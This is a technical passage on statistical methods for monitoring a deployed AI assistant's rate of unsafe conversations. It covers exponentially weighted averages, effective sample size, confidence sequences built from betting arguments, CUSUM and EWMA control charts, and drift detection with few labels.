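The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same variance as the weighted average. If the labels are independent and each has variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights, while a plain average of n labels has variance σ²/n. Setting these equal gives an effective sample size of 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Pinterest's dashboard uses the same formula for its unequal sampling weights.

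Once the starting value has faded, the weights are λ, λq, λq² and so on. Their squares form a geometric series:

λ²(1 + q² + q⁴ + …) = λ²/(1 − q²) = λ/(2 − λ)

The effective sample size is therefore (2 − λ)/λ, or 199 when λ = 0.01. For the corrected average after t conversations, dividing each weight by 1 − q^t gives:

effective sample size = (2 − λ)/λ × (1 − q^t)/(1 + q^t)

The table shows how this grows for λ = 0.01. The last column is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound if no conversation has been unsafe, using the effective sample size as n.

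| Conversations logged | Weight left on an uncorrected starting value | Effective sample size after correction | Upper bound on a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 49 | 5.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 92 | 3.2% |
| 200 | 13% | 152 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 180 | 1.6% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 196 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 199 | 1.5% |

Half a day of traffic brings the estimate almost to its maximum precision. Nagler, Brock and Palm (2026) stress in *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* that the effective sample size depends mainly on the smoothing weight, not on how many observations the average has processed. A company with a million conversations a day and the same λ would reach the same ceiling of 199 in less than a minute. Heavier traffic only shortens the period that the estimate covers.

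An equal-weight window of W conversations has the same effective sample size, W, as an exponential average with λ = 2/(W + 1). In pandas, the operator can enter W directly as the "span". The data in the window and the exponential average also have the same average age, which is 99 conversations when W = 199 and λ = 0.01. At those settings, the window ignores everything before the latest 199 conversations, while the exponential average still gives those older conversations 14% of its weight.

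By this approximation, a clean record can't support a declaration at a 1% limit until the effective sample size reaches 299. That requires λ to be less than 2/300, about 0.0067, because at exactly that value the effective sample size approaches 299 but never reaches it. With λ = 0.005, the operator could declare after 388 clean conversations, 89 more than a plain count requires.

The ceiling applies only to the weighted average. A plain count of 1,000 clean conversations gives an upper bound of 0.3%, which is valid if the assistant hasn't changed. The dashboard gives 1.5% because it gives little weight to most of those conversations, as if they were out of date. An operator who believes they are still relevant should use the plain count. Otherwise, the operator has only about 199 conversations' worth of evidence about the current assistant.

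### An interval for a weighted rate

The simplest way to get an interval is to replace n with the effective sample size in an ordinary formula. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) does this for the Wilson interval and others, following a 1998 method by Korn and Graubard for survey data. For clustered data, it can also adjust for having few clusters.

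For a corrected reading A and an effective sample size of 199, the operator treats the log as if it held 199 conversations, of which 199A were unsafe. That count is usually not a whole number, but the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas both accept fractions. A reading of 1% corresponds to 1.99 unsafe conversations in 199 and has an upper bound of about 3.1%.

This is only approximate when unsafe conversations are rare, because the effective sample size matches the variance of the weighted average but not the shape of its distribution. An unsafe conversation that has just ended counts as two unsafe conversations out of 199. It counts as one after 69 safe conversations, and as half of one after 138. The weighted average is about a third more skewed than a plain average with the same variance, so unusually high readings are more common than the formula implies.

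Direct calculation gives the approximation's error rates when the true rate is exactly at a limit of 1%. With λ = 0.01, the one-sided Wilson lower bound lies above 1% at about 7% of moments, instead of the nominal 5%, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at about 3%. The upper bounds err less often than the nominal 5%. With λ = 0.005, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound falls below 1% at about 1% of moments and the Wilson upper bound at about 2%. Either method is therefore acceptable for a single declaration that the rate is below the limit, but the Wilson lower bound will signal a breach somewhat too often. These figures apply to one check at a moment chosen in advance, and repeated checks raise the risk of error.

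Correlation between conversations reduces the effective sample size further. If neighboring labels have a correlation of φ, and the correlation fades as φ², φ³ and so on with distance, the variance of the exponential average grows by a factor of (1 + qφ)/(1 − qφ). With λ = 0.01, a correlation of 0.3 cuts the effective sample size from 199 to 108, and a correlation of 0.6 cuts it to 51. Nagler and colleagues simulated series with these two correlations and found that 90% bands calculated assuming independence had coverage far below 90%. Their bootstrap method did much better, though its coverage was still slightly too low when the correlation was 0.6 and the effective sample size was small.

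### Discounted counts

A Bayesian alternative is to keep two discounted counts, one of unsafe conversations and one of safe ones. After each conversation, the software multiplies both counts by q and adds 1 to the one that matches the conversation. The unsafe count divided by the sum of the two equals the corrected exponential average. Adding a prior to the counts gives a Beta distribution for the rate, as in the Jeffreys interval.

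The interval is wider because the counts add up to at most 1 + q + q² + … = 1/λ. With λ = 0.01 the total is 100, about half the effective sample size. A conversation with half the weight of the newest one adds half as much to the total but only a quarter as much to the variance, so using the total as the sample size overstates the variance of the average. With a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior, the upper bound is 2.9% for a clean record and 4.6% for an estimated rate of 1%. These are about 1.5 to 2 times the bounds from the effective sample size. To get the upper bound below 1% with a clean record, the operator would need λ of about 0.0034 or less.

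Whether the extra width is a fault depends on what the operator wants the interval to cover. If the rate is constant, the interval is wider than it needs to be. If the rate drifts, each multiplication by q can account for the possibility that the assistant may have changed since the last conversation, which makes older evidence less reliable. How well this works depends on the choice of λ, and a sudden jump can still leave the current rate outside the interval.

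*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) compares several formulas for the effective sample size of weighted data from recommendation systems. They include the usual formula, based on the sum of squared weights, and 1 divided by the largest weight, which here is 1/λ, or 100. In the paper's synthetic tests, correcting normal intervals for a low effective sample size reduced the amount of data needed for adequate coverage by a factor of up to 60.

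Jeunen and colleagues also use formulas that multiply each weight by the size of the outcome. In a safety log, where a safe conversation scores 0, such a formula would count only the unsafe ones. The two unsafe conversations from 10 and 50 places ago would have an effective size of 1.9. Reporting this number beside the estimate is useful because the precision of a rare rate depends mostly on the number of events observed.

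### A bound that allows the rate to change

The intervals so far assume a constant rate or allow for drift only loosely. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved a bound that holds even if the rate is different for every conversation. They needed it for bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to learn. In their version, the payoffs change at unknown times, and the program gives older results less weight and uses past results to choose which option to try next.

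For safety labels, let p̄ be the average of the true rates at each graded conversation, using the same weights as the reading A. Let n* be the effective sample size and N the total discounted count, which is at most 1/λ. For any margin ε and any positive η that the user chooses:

P(A − p̄ > ε) ≤ ⌈ln N/ln(1 + η)⌉ × exp(−2n*ε²(1 − η²/16))

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and the same bound applies to readings that are too low. The terms with η are the price of letting earlier results influence which conversations the operator grades, for example by grading more after a bad hour. If the operator fixes the selection in advance, they disappear:

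P(A − p̄ > ε) ≤ exp(−2n*ε²)

This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of limited quantities, with the effective sample size in place of n.

At λ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the simple version gives a margin of 8.7 percentage points, and the full version with the best choice of η gives about 11.5. If no events were observed, the upper bound would therefore be 8.7% instead of 1.5%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes an effective sample size of about 15,000, or a λ of about 0.00013. The margin is wide because the inequality has to hold for any outcomes between 0 and 1, including ones with far more variance than an event that occurs 1% of the time.

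*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) applies Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, to equal-weight windows. For 199 conversations at a rate of 1%, the inequality gives a two-sided margin of 3.2 points, compared with 9.6 from Hoeffding. But an operator has to estimate the variance from the same data, and the paper's formula for that case adds a term of 5.0 points even when the window is clean. None of these bounds is much use to the support assistant at a 1% limit. They make more sense for large operators who can use a very small λ and want a guarantee that doesn't depend on a constant rate.

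### How far the reading lags

The exponential average estimates the p̄ in that bound, which is a weighted average of past rates rather than today's rate. Nagler and colleagues also define their target as a smoothed mean, because one observation at each moment is too little to estimate the rate at that moment without strong assumptions.

Suppose the assistant's true rate has long been 0.5% and jumps to 3% after a bad update. After k more conversations, the expected reading is:

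3% − 2.5% × 0.99^k

The expected reading passes the 1% limit after 23 conversations and 2% after 92, which takes a little over two hours. It reaches 2.9% after 321. The actual reading moves in jumps because only about one conversation in 33 is now unsafe, and each unsafe one adds almost a full percentage point.

The lag is longer when the rate falls. If the operator fixes the problem after the reading has settled at 3%, the expected reading takes 161 conversations, nearly four hours, to fall below 1%. In the meantime, someone watching the dashboard could easily conclude that the fix had failed.

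After the rate changes, a small λ can produce a narrow interval that misses the true rate. With λ = 0.001, the effective sample size is 1,999. After 92 conversations at the new rate of 3%, the expected reading is 0.72%, and the two-sided Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 1.2%. With λ = 0.01, the expected reading is 2% and the interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, which includes the true rate. The interval formula accounts for sampling noise but not for the error from including conversations from before the change.

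### Choosing the smoothing weight

The table compares five smoothing weights. The lag is the number of conversations before the expected reading passes 2% after a jump from 0.5% to 3%.

| λ | Half-life | Largest effective sample size | Standard error at 1% | Upper bound on a clean record | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 39 | 1.6 points | 7.4% | 18 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 199 | 0.71 points | 1.5% | 92 |
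| 0.005 | 138 | 399 | 0.50 points | 0.75% | 183 |
| 0.002 | 346 | 999 | 0.31 points | 0.30% | 458 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1,999 | 0.22 points | 0.15% | 916 |

Dividing λ by ten makes the lag ten times longer but reduces the standard error only by a factor of about three. The best compromise depends on how quickly the rate changes. If it drifts steadily by d per conversation, the reading is out of date by roughly d/λ, because its data are about 1/λ conversations old on average. The sampling variance is roughly pλ/2. The mean squared error is therefore about:

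(d/λ)² + pλ/2

This is smallest when λ = (4d²/p)^(1/3). For a rate near 1% that rises by half a percentage point over a week, the best λ is about 0.0006. If the same rise takes a day, the best λ is about 0.002. The running example's λ of 0.01 would be best only if the rate were moving by about 5 percentage points a day. That value may still suit an alarm for sudden failures, but it is a poor setting for measuring a rate that is usually stable.

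Han and colleagues show that the best length for an equal-weight window is inversely proportional to the drift raised to the power of two-thirds, so if the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) uses the same power to set the discount factor in Garivier and Moulines' method from the total change expected over the period.

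Values of λ recommended in other fields can be much too large for rare events. Ross and colleagues report that λ between 0.1 and 0.3 is usually recommended for charts that detect changes, and they use 0.2 to monitor classifier errors. With λ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 9, and a single unsafe conversation in a safety log would raise the estimated rate from zero to 20%. By contrast, *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) tracks a false-positive rate with windows of thousands of samples. A shorter window detected a change sooner but limited how narrow the confidence interval could become, and 10,000 samples was a good compromise in that test. A window of that size is equivalent to λ = 0.0002, or ten days of the support assistant's traffic.

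Operators rarely know how fast the rate will change, so some methods choose the window from the data. Han and colleagues compare each window with all the shorter ones inside it. If a long window's average differs from a short one's by more than their two noise allowances combined, the method counts the excess as bias from old data. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of bias and noise. If the rate changed once and has been stable since, the error is close to what an operator who knew the date of the change would get. Baby, Tang and colleagues (*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, 2025) get a similar guarantee from wavelets, which describe a series as a sum of patterns at different timescales. Their method can also follow a complicated trend that would force an averaging window to be very short.

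These guarantees delay detection when events are rare. Suppose the assistant has run for ten days at 0.5% before the jump to 3%, and the operator uses Han and colleagues' formula with an error probability of 5% for each allowance. The averages will differ by more than the allowances only after about 1,500 conversations, or a day and a half, at the new rate. Their theorem requires a stricter error probability, which would make the delay even longer. A carefully chosen fixed λ is probably good enough for a log of this size, and the adaptive methods become more attractive as traffic grows.

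### Busy days and quiet nights

Traffic isn't spread evenly over the day, so the operator has to decide whether weights should decline with each conversation or with elapsed time. For time-based weights, pandas accepts a half-life in hours or days and a timestamp for each observation.

Suppose 900 of the assistant's 1,000 daily conversations arrive during the 12 daytime hours and the other 100 at night. Weighting by conversation keeps the effective sample size at 199, but the half-life of 69 conversations lasts 55 minutes by day and over eight hours at night. As a result, the reading at six in the morning still largely reflects the previous evening. Weighting by time, with a half-life of an hour and 40 minutes, keeps the lag constant, but the precision varies. The effective sample size approaches about 360 by day and falls to about 40 by the end of the night. With time weighting, one unsafe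 conversation raises the reading by about half a percentage point in the afternoon and by 5 points before dawn.

Weighting by conversation suits an estimate that the operator compares with a fixed limit, because the estimate's noise stays the same. Weighting by time is better when the operator has promised to notice a problem within a set number of hours, but the effective sample size used for the interval then changes at every update. The software can recalculate it from running totals of the weights and the squared weights.

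Averaging daily rates is a third option, but it can waste a lot of data. If six days have 1,000 conversations each and a holiday has 100, the plain average of the seven daily rates has an effective sample size of about 3,060, out of 6,100 conversations. This is because the 100 holiday conversations count as much as the 1,000 on any other day. Han and colleagues avoid this by pooling all the conversations in the window, so that each counts equally. Pooling estimates the rate per conversation, while averaging daily rates estimates the rate on a typical day.

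### Resets after an update

The operator knows when a model is updated. If the average continues through the update with λ = 0.01, conversations with the old version still account for half the weight after 69 new conversations and a tenth after 230. With λ = 0.001, they account for at least a tenth of the weight for 2,300 conversations, or more than two days. Throughout that time, the average would understate how much better or worse the new version is.

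Resetting the average at the update removes this error. The new average starts with no data, so it needs the start-up correction and an interval that reflects its small effective sample size. Starting it from the old version's rate would bring the error back. During a gradual rollout, when both versions serve customers at once, each version needs its own average.

After a reset, a small λ reduces precision very little, because the corrected average at first weights all conversations almost equally. With λ = 0.001, 300 conversations have an effective sample size of 298, and if no failures were recorded, the operator could declare the failure rate below 1% after 302 conversations. With λ = 0.01, the operator could never do so, even with no failures. For an assistant that changes mainly through updates, a small λ with a reset at each update is therefore better than a large λ that continually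 discounts older conversations.

Some changes can't be tied to a specific date. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes sudden, gradual and incremental changes from recurrent ones, in which an earlier pattern returns, as it might every holiday season. Many of the detectors it surveys monitor a classifier's error rate. When they detect a change, they retrain the classifier on recent data and clear the stored window. Ross and colleagues also discard all earlier data after detecting a change.

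Copying this into a safety monitor can hide a problem. If an alarm alone triggers a reset, the new average leaves out the unsafe conversations that caused the alarm, so the dashboard no longer reflects them even though nobody has fixed the assistant. Some detectors retrain on observations from a warning period before the alarm. That is sensible for a classifier, but an average that started at the warning would be too high, because a run of unsafe conversations triggered the warning. The operator should reset the average when the assistant changes, including changes to its instructions, tools or help articles, and should set that rule before seeing the readings.

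### A short and a long memory together

A single average can't both react quickly and give a precise estimate, but an operator can keep two, one for each purpose. *Filtering without recursion and some of its uses in financial economics* (2026) describes weights that blend several half-lives, such as 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 periods, into one average that reacts to recent events and still keeps some weight on the distant past.

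Blending two averages has a limited benefit for a safety rate. An equal mix of λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.001 has an effective sample size of about 545, the same as a single average with λ = 0.0037. After the jump from 0.5% to 3%, the mix passes 1% after 44 conversations, compared with 61 for the single average, but it takes 292 to pass 2%, compared with 250, because half of it still depends on the slow average.

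Showing the two averages separately is more informative. Ross and colleagues similarly compare an exponential average with a plain average of everything since the last reset. The fast average follows the current error rate, and the slow one estimates the rate before any change. The slow average also suits declarations that an assistant meets a limit, because at λ = 0.001 its effective sample size of 1,999 is close to the 1,941 conversations at which an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% had an 82% chance of passing at a 1% limit.

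The gap between the fast and slow averages is a sign of recent change, and it needs its own standard error. The averages share their newest data, so part of their noise cancels out. At a true rate of 1%, the standard error of the gap is 0.61 percentage points, while treating the averages as independent would give 0.74. A gap of half a point is less than one standard error, so ordinary noise could easily produce it. Some alert rules signal a problem only when both a short and a long window cross a threshold.

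## What goes wrong when the reading is checked continually?

A 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate only if the operator checks it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. An operator who recalculates it after every conversation will eventually see it exclude the true rate, even if the assistant never changes. Confidence sequences avoid this by using wider intervals that stay valid however often the operator checks them. With control charts, false alarms still happen, but the operator sets how far apart they are on average. The calculations below again assume independent conversations and correct labels.

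### How the errors add up

Suppose the support assistant's true unsafe rate is exactly 1%, and the operator declares it below 1% as soon as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound falls below 1%. Extending the log from 299 conversations to 773, as in the earlier example, raises the chance of a false declaration from 5% to almost 11%. By 1,941 conversations, two days after launch, the chance is about 17%.

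The figure rises slowly towards 100%. When the log has grown a hundredfold, the old conversations make up only 1% of it, so the new estimate is almost independent of the old one and has a nearly fresh chance of missing the true rate. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest errors of a running average, measured in standard errors, grow roughly as √(2 ln ln n). This growth is extremely slow but unbounded, so the errors eventually exceed any fixed multiple of the standard error.

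A rolling average has new chances to produce a false alarm much sooner, because it gives old data less and less weight. At λ = 0.01 and a true rate of exactly 1%, the one-sided Wilson lower bound is wrongly above the limit 7% of the time, in short bursts that occur about three times a day. An operator who treated each burst as a breach would roll back a compliant assistant within hours.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm when each check uses a separate batch. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a Python library for evaluating AI systems, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in t independent checks as 1 − (1 − α)^t, where α is the false alarm rate of a single check. For weekly checks with an α of 5%, that is 93% over a year.

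Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the effect by simulating 1,000 sequences of 1,000 labels, each label with a 60% chance of being 1. They recalculated two lower bounds on the rate as the labels came in, one from the normal approximation and one from the betting method described below. A sequence counted as a false alarm if the bound ever rose above 60%, and they aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The normal bound's false-alarm rate quickly passed 10%, while the betting bound's stayed below it. When they checked only once, at a fixed sample size, both bounds stayed within the 10% limit. The normal approximation works well at a rate of 60%, so the failure came from the repeated checks rather than from rare events.

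If the number of checks is known, the operator can divide the error allowance among them (a Bonferroni correction). For 52 weekly checks, each check gets 5%/52, or about 0.1%. Declaring from a clean log then takes 692 conversations instead of 299, which is still only about a tenth of the 7,000 available each week. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, a study of mortgage models, found that intervals corrected for 36 planned checks were about as wide as confidence sequences.

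Dividing the error allowance over an unlimited number of checks widens the intervals more. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried halving each check's share of the allowance, and the intervals stopped shrinking as data accumulated. Making the share inversely proportional to the square of the check number worked better, but the bound was still looser than the betting bound. In Xu's simulations, a confidence sequence was 27% to 34% narrower after 240 checks than intervals from a similar scheme.

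Dashboards also show many rates at once, for different harms, languages or products. With 20 independent rates, all exactly at their limits, there is a 64% chance that at least one wrongly passes a single 5% test. Errors in related rates tend to occur together, which lowers this figure, but the operator rarely knows by how much. Testing each rate at 0.25% (5%/20) keeps the total chance at or below 5% however the rates are related, but raises the number of failure-free conversations each rate needs from 299 to 597. Continual checking further raises each rate's chance of passing wrongly.

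### Betting against the limit

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct intervals from an imaginary gamble. The operator starts with one dollar and, before each conversation, bets that the true unsafe rate is below some candidate value m. If X is the next label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the money is multiplied by:

1 − β(X − m)

The operator chooses the stake β before seeing X and keeps it between 0 and 1/(1 − m) so that the money can't become negative. If the true rate is m, the average of X − m is zero and the game is fair. If the true rate is lower, a sensible stake makes money in the long run.

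For m = 1% and a stake of 0.505, each safe conversation multiplies the money by 1.00505 and each unsafe one halves it. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.00505 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.

By Ville's inequality, an operator who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars. To see why, suppose the operator stops on reaching 20. Stopping doesn't make a fair game profitable, so the average final amount is still at most one dollar, and the chance of finishing with 20 can be at most 1 in 20. An operator who declares the rate below 1% on reaching 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever declaring it wrongly, however many times they check.

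This gives a rule the operator can apply by hand. The money reaches 20 dollars after 595 conversations, plus about 139 more for each unsafe one. The operator can check after every conversation, and an unsafe one only delays the declaration.

The wait can be longer than under the fixed plan. If the true rate is 0.5%, the operator can declare after about 1,940 conversations on average, and about half the time within 1,430, but an 82% chance of passing takes about 2,800 conversations, compared with 1,941 under the fixed plan. The stake of 0.505 is best for a true rate of 0.5%. If the true rate were 0.8%, this stake would lose money on average, and the assistant might never pass. Staking the maximum would reach 20 dollars after 299 clean conversations, as quickly as the single test, but one unsafe conversation would lose everything.

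The guarantee also covers a rate that changes, provided it never falls below 1%. It doesn't cover an assistant that is very safe one week and dangerous the next, even if its average rate is above 1%, because the operator may win 20 dollars in the good week, when the rate really is below 1%.

### From one limit to an interval

To get an interval, the operator plays a separate game against every candidate rate at once. At any moment, the interval contains the rates against which the operator's money has never reached 20 dollars. The game against the true rate is fair, so the interval has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding that rate. These intervals form a confidence sequence, which *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines as a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability.

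The stake still has to suit an unknown true rate. One solution is to divide the first dollar among many bets, each aimed at a different true rate, and add up the results. With a Beta(1, 200) distribution, 87% of the dollar goes on rates below 1%. After x unsafe conversations in n, the money in the game against m is:

B(x + 1, n − x + 200)/[B(1, 200) × m^x × (1 − m)^(n − x)]

B is the beta function, which standard statistical software includes. The interval is the values of m for which this expression is less than 20. For 2 unsafe conversations in 200, the upper end is 4.3%, compared with the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound of 3.1%.

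The Beta distribution looks like a Bayesian prior, but a bad choice does less harm here because it widens the interval without weakening the guarantee, as long as the operator fixes the distribution before seeing the data. Howard and colleagues explain that every such confidence sequence has to be tuned, because narrowing it at one sample size widens it at others.

They also give a formula that needs no search over candidates. For safe-or-unsafe labels, the two-sided 95% version is:

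p̂ ± 0.85√[(ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/0.05))/n]

It is easy to program but very wide for rare events, because it allows for as much variance as a 50% rate would have. Howard and colleagues themselves recommend it only when a simple formula is essential. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give a closed formula that adapts to the observed variance, and its one-sided version would allow a declaration after about 615 clean conversations. The table compares how many conversations each method needs to declare a rate below 1%, using one-sided versions where they exist.

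| Method | If none is unsafe | If 1 in 200 is unsafe | Valid at every check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 299 | 1,200 | No |
| Single bet, stake 0.505 | 595 | 1,940 | Yes |
| Mixture of bets, Beta(1, 200) | 409 | 2,900 | Yes |
| Simple formula from Howard and colleagues | 41,700 | 170,000 | Yes |

A well-chosen sequence therefore needs about one and a half to two and a half times as many conversations in this example. This fits a more general result from Howard and colleagues, who describe a sequence that stays less than twice as wide as ordinary fixed-sample intervals while the sample grows by a factor of 100,000. Widening an interval by up to a factor of two is equivalent to losing up to three quarters of the data.

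### A tolerated increase

An operator may care less about a fixed limit than about whether live behaviour is worse than it was in testing. Almost any change in traffic will shift the rate a little, and an alarm for every shift would be useless. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm only when:

lower bound on the live rate > upper bound on the test rate + tolerated increase

The live bound comes from a confidence sequence because the operator checks it repeatedly. The test is finished, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough there. If each bound has an error rate of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

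Suppose pre-release tests found 5 unsafe conversations in 2,000, or 0.25%. The 97.5% upper bound on that rate is 0.58%, so with a tolerated increase of half a percentage point, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the live rate passes 1.08%. A smaller test set would raise that threshold and delay the alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the rule on a classifier of handwritten digits, allowing the error rate to rise by 10 percentage points. Only one of their image corruptions, shifting the digits, consistently set off the alarm, although it arguably looks the least harmful to a person. They warn that the betting bound assumes a constant rate. For drifting traffic, they use another confidence sequence, developed by Howard and colleagues, which tracks the average of the changing rates.

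### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to watch production lines. A chart eventually gives a false alarm, and its designer chooses the average time until that happens, called the average run length. With an average run length of 30 days, the chance of a false alarm in the first week is about one in five.

The exponentially weighted chart uses the same rolling average as the dashboard. Ross and colleagues signal a change when the average exceeds p₀ + Lσ, where p₀ is the rate before any change, σ is the standard error of the rolling average at that rate, and L is the control limit. No simple formula gives the L for a particular run length, so they simulate streams of labels at many values of L and keep the one that produces the desired run length. They repeat this for a range of values of p₀ and fit a polynomial to the results. The estimate of p₀ changes with each label,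 so they use the polynomial to update L while the chart is running.

Their published polynomials are for λ = 0.2 and rates of 1% or more, so a safety monitor needs its own simulation. The usual choice of three standard errors can give too many false alarms. For an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% and λ = 0.01, it puts the threshold at 2.0%, which gives a false alarm about every two days. Raising the average run length to 30 days requires a threshold of about 3.1%, more than five standard errors, because the distribution of rare events has a long upper tail.

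Ross and colleagues' chart compares the assistant with its own past, so it can't detect an assistant that has been over the limit since launch. An operator with a fixed limit should instead set p₀ from an acceptable rate.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a score that rises with each unsafe conversation, falls slightly with each safe one, and never goes below zero. To detect a jump from 0.5% to 3%, an unsafe conversation adds ln(3%/0.5%) = 1.79 and a safe one subtracts 0.0255. Each change is the logarithm of the outcome's probability at 3% divided by its probability at 0.5%. With an alarm level of 5.6, the average run length is about 30 days, and any four unsafe conversations within about 60 will trigger the alarm. An outbreak of one copied attack would also trigger it, which may be useful, but such clusters make false alarms more frequent than the calculation implies.

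After a jump to 3%, both charts take an average of 180 to 190 conversations to signal, or about four and a half hours. The choice of chart matters less than its calibration. CUSUM is designed to detect abrupt changes of a chosen size, while the weighted chart's advantage is that it uses a number already on the dashboard.

Using more charts produces more false alarms, just as using more intervals does. Twenty charts, each with an average run length of 30 days, give a false alarm about every day and a half. To bring the total back to one a month, each chart needs an average run length of 600 days. For the CUSUM, that means raising the alarm level from 5.6 to about 8.6, which adds only about 100 conversations to the detection delay. Watching many rates is therefore practical if the operator plans for it.

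### Why a long good record delays the alarm

A confidence sequence that has run since launch reacts slowly because it estimates the average over the whole period. Suppose the assistant runs for ten days at 0.5%, with 50 unsafe conversations in 10,000, and then jumps to 3%. The overall average takes another 2,500 conversations to pass 1%. The lower end of the mixture sequence passes 1% after about 4,800 conversations, almost five days after the jump. If the jump came after 100 days at 0.5%, the average alone would take 25 days to pass 1%. The charts signal the same jump on the first day, but they also give false alarms, while the sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever giving one.

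GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial, shows the same trade-off for an AI assistant's hallucination rate. Each simulated week has 100 conversations, 20 of them labelled by people, and the threshold is 30%. When the true rate stayed at 28% for 50 weeks, ordinary weekly intervals gave four false alarms and the confidence sequence gave none. In a second run, the rate began rising after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The sequence raised its alarm in week 38, when the rate was about 55%. Each result comes from a single simulated run. The tutorial set the sequence to only 70% confidence, and a 95% sequence would have raised the alarm no earlier.

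One remedy is to start a new test at intervals. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting one at each time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests raises one. If each test has an error rate of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. Xu starts a new confidence sequence every month and raises an alarm when the sequences no longer have any value in common. At a 5% error rate, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

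The guarantee depends heavily on how often a new test starts. If one starts after every conversation, a 5% error rate guarantees an average run length of only 20 conversations. If one starts every morning, an error rate of 1 in 30 guarantees an average of 30 days. Each morning the operator would start a new bet, with one dollar, that the rate is above 1%, and would raise an alarm if any of these bets reached 30 dollars. If the stakes were chosen for a rate of 3%, a jump to that level would trigger the alarm roughly 300 conversations after the next bet starts. This is slower than the CUSUM, but the guarantee holds for any assistant whose rate stays at or below 1%, and the operator doesn't need to know its normal rate.

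### Bands for the rolling average

None of these sequences applies directly to an exponentially weighted average. Nagler and colleagues build a band around this average meant to contain the weighted average of the true rates throughout a fixed monitoring period.

The method first simulates the errors. For each new observation, the software takes the difference from the previous average and multiplies it by a random number. The random numbers change gradually, so that neighbouring errors are related as they are in real data. The software then applies the same exponential average to the results, which produces one artificial history of errors. About 100 histories are enough. The software uses a fifth of them to estimate the standard error at each moment. It uses the rest to find how many standard errors the *largest* error reaches over a whole stretch of time, and that multiple sets the width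 of the band for the next stretch. Each stretch is twice as long as the one before and gets an equal share of the error allowance. The software updates everything as data arrive and stores no past observations.

In the main simulations, each series had 3,500 observations and the band had to hold for the last 2,600, which would be two and a half days for the support assistant. The target was 90% coverage of that entire period. Coverage was above the target when the correlation between neighbours was 0.3, and slightly below it in the case already mentioned, where the correlation was 0.6 and the effective sample was small. Each setting had only 150 repetitions, so a measured coverage near 90% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. An adapted confidence sequence was among the methods that failed because they assumed independence.

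The simulated noise was normally distributed or somewhat heavier-tailed, whereas safety data are mostly zeros with an occasional one. At λ = 0.01 and a rate of 1%, the reading is based on the equivalent of about two unsafe conversations, but the theory behind the band requires a large effective sample. If the log contains no unsafe conversations, every artificial error is zero, so the band has zero width. The method looks more promising for a large operator using a small λ, or for a metric that varies with every conversation, such as a severity score.

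### Few human labels, or none

All these methods need labels, and people can grade only a small part of the traffic. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method designed to control the probability of an alarm when no harmful change has happened, and then to detect real changes as quickly as possible. GLIDE implements the method by computing a prediction-powered estimate for each batch and feeding the estimates into a confidence sequence. The operator must set the weight on the machine labels using only earlier batches. Otherwise the weight would depend on the data it is applied to, and the confidence sequence's guarantee might not hold.

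This design works poorly at a 1% limit because the sequence treats each batch as one observation. Even if every batch's estimate were exact, the 95% lower bound in GLIDE's version would be at least 4.5/t below the running average after t batches. After a year of weekly batches, that gap is at least 8.7 percentage points, however many conversations each batch contains. Rescaling the estimates to allow for the machine labels can triple it. The method suits the tutorial's 30% threshold much better than a 1% one, which would require hundreds of small batches.

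In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use no labels from live traffic. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, and use labelled data to choose a threshold separating high errors from low ones. An alarm sounds when the share of live cases above the threshold rises by more than a tolerated amount. The second model only needs to rank cases roughly. In tests on four datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet caught 40% to 90% of high-error cases, and usually no more than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

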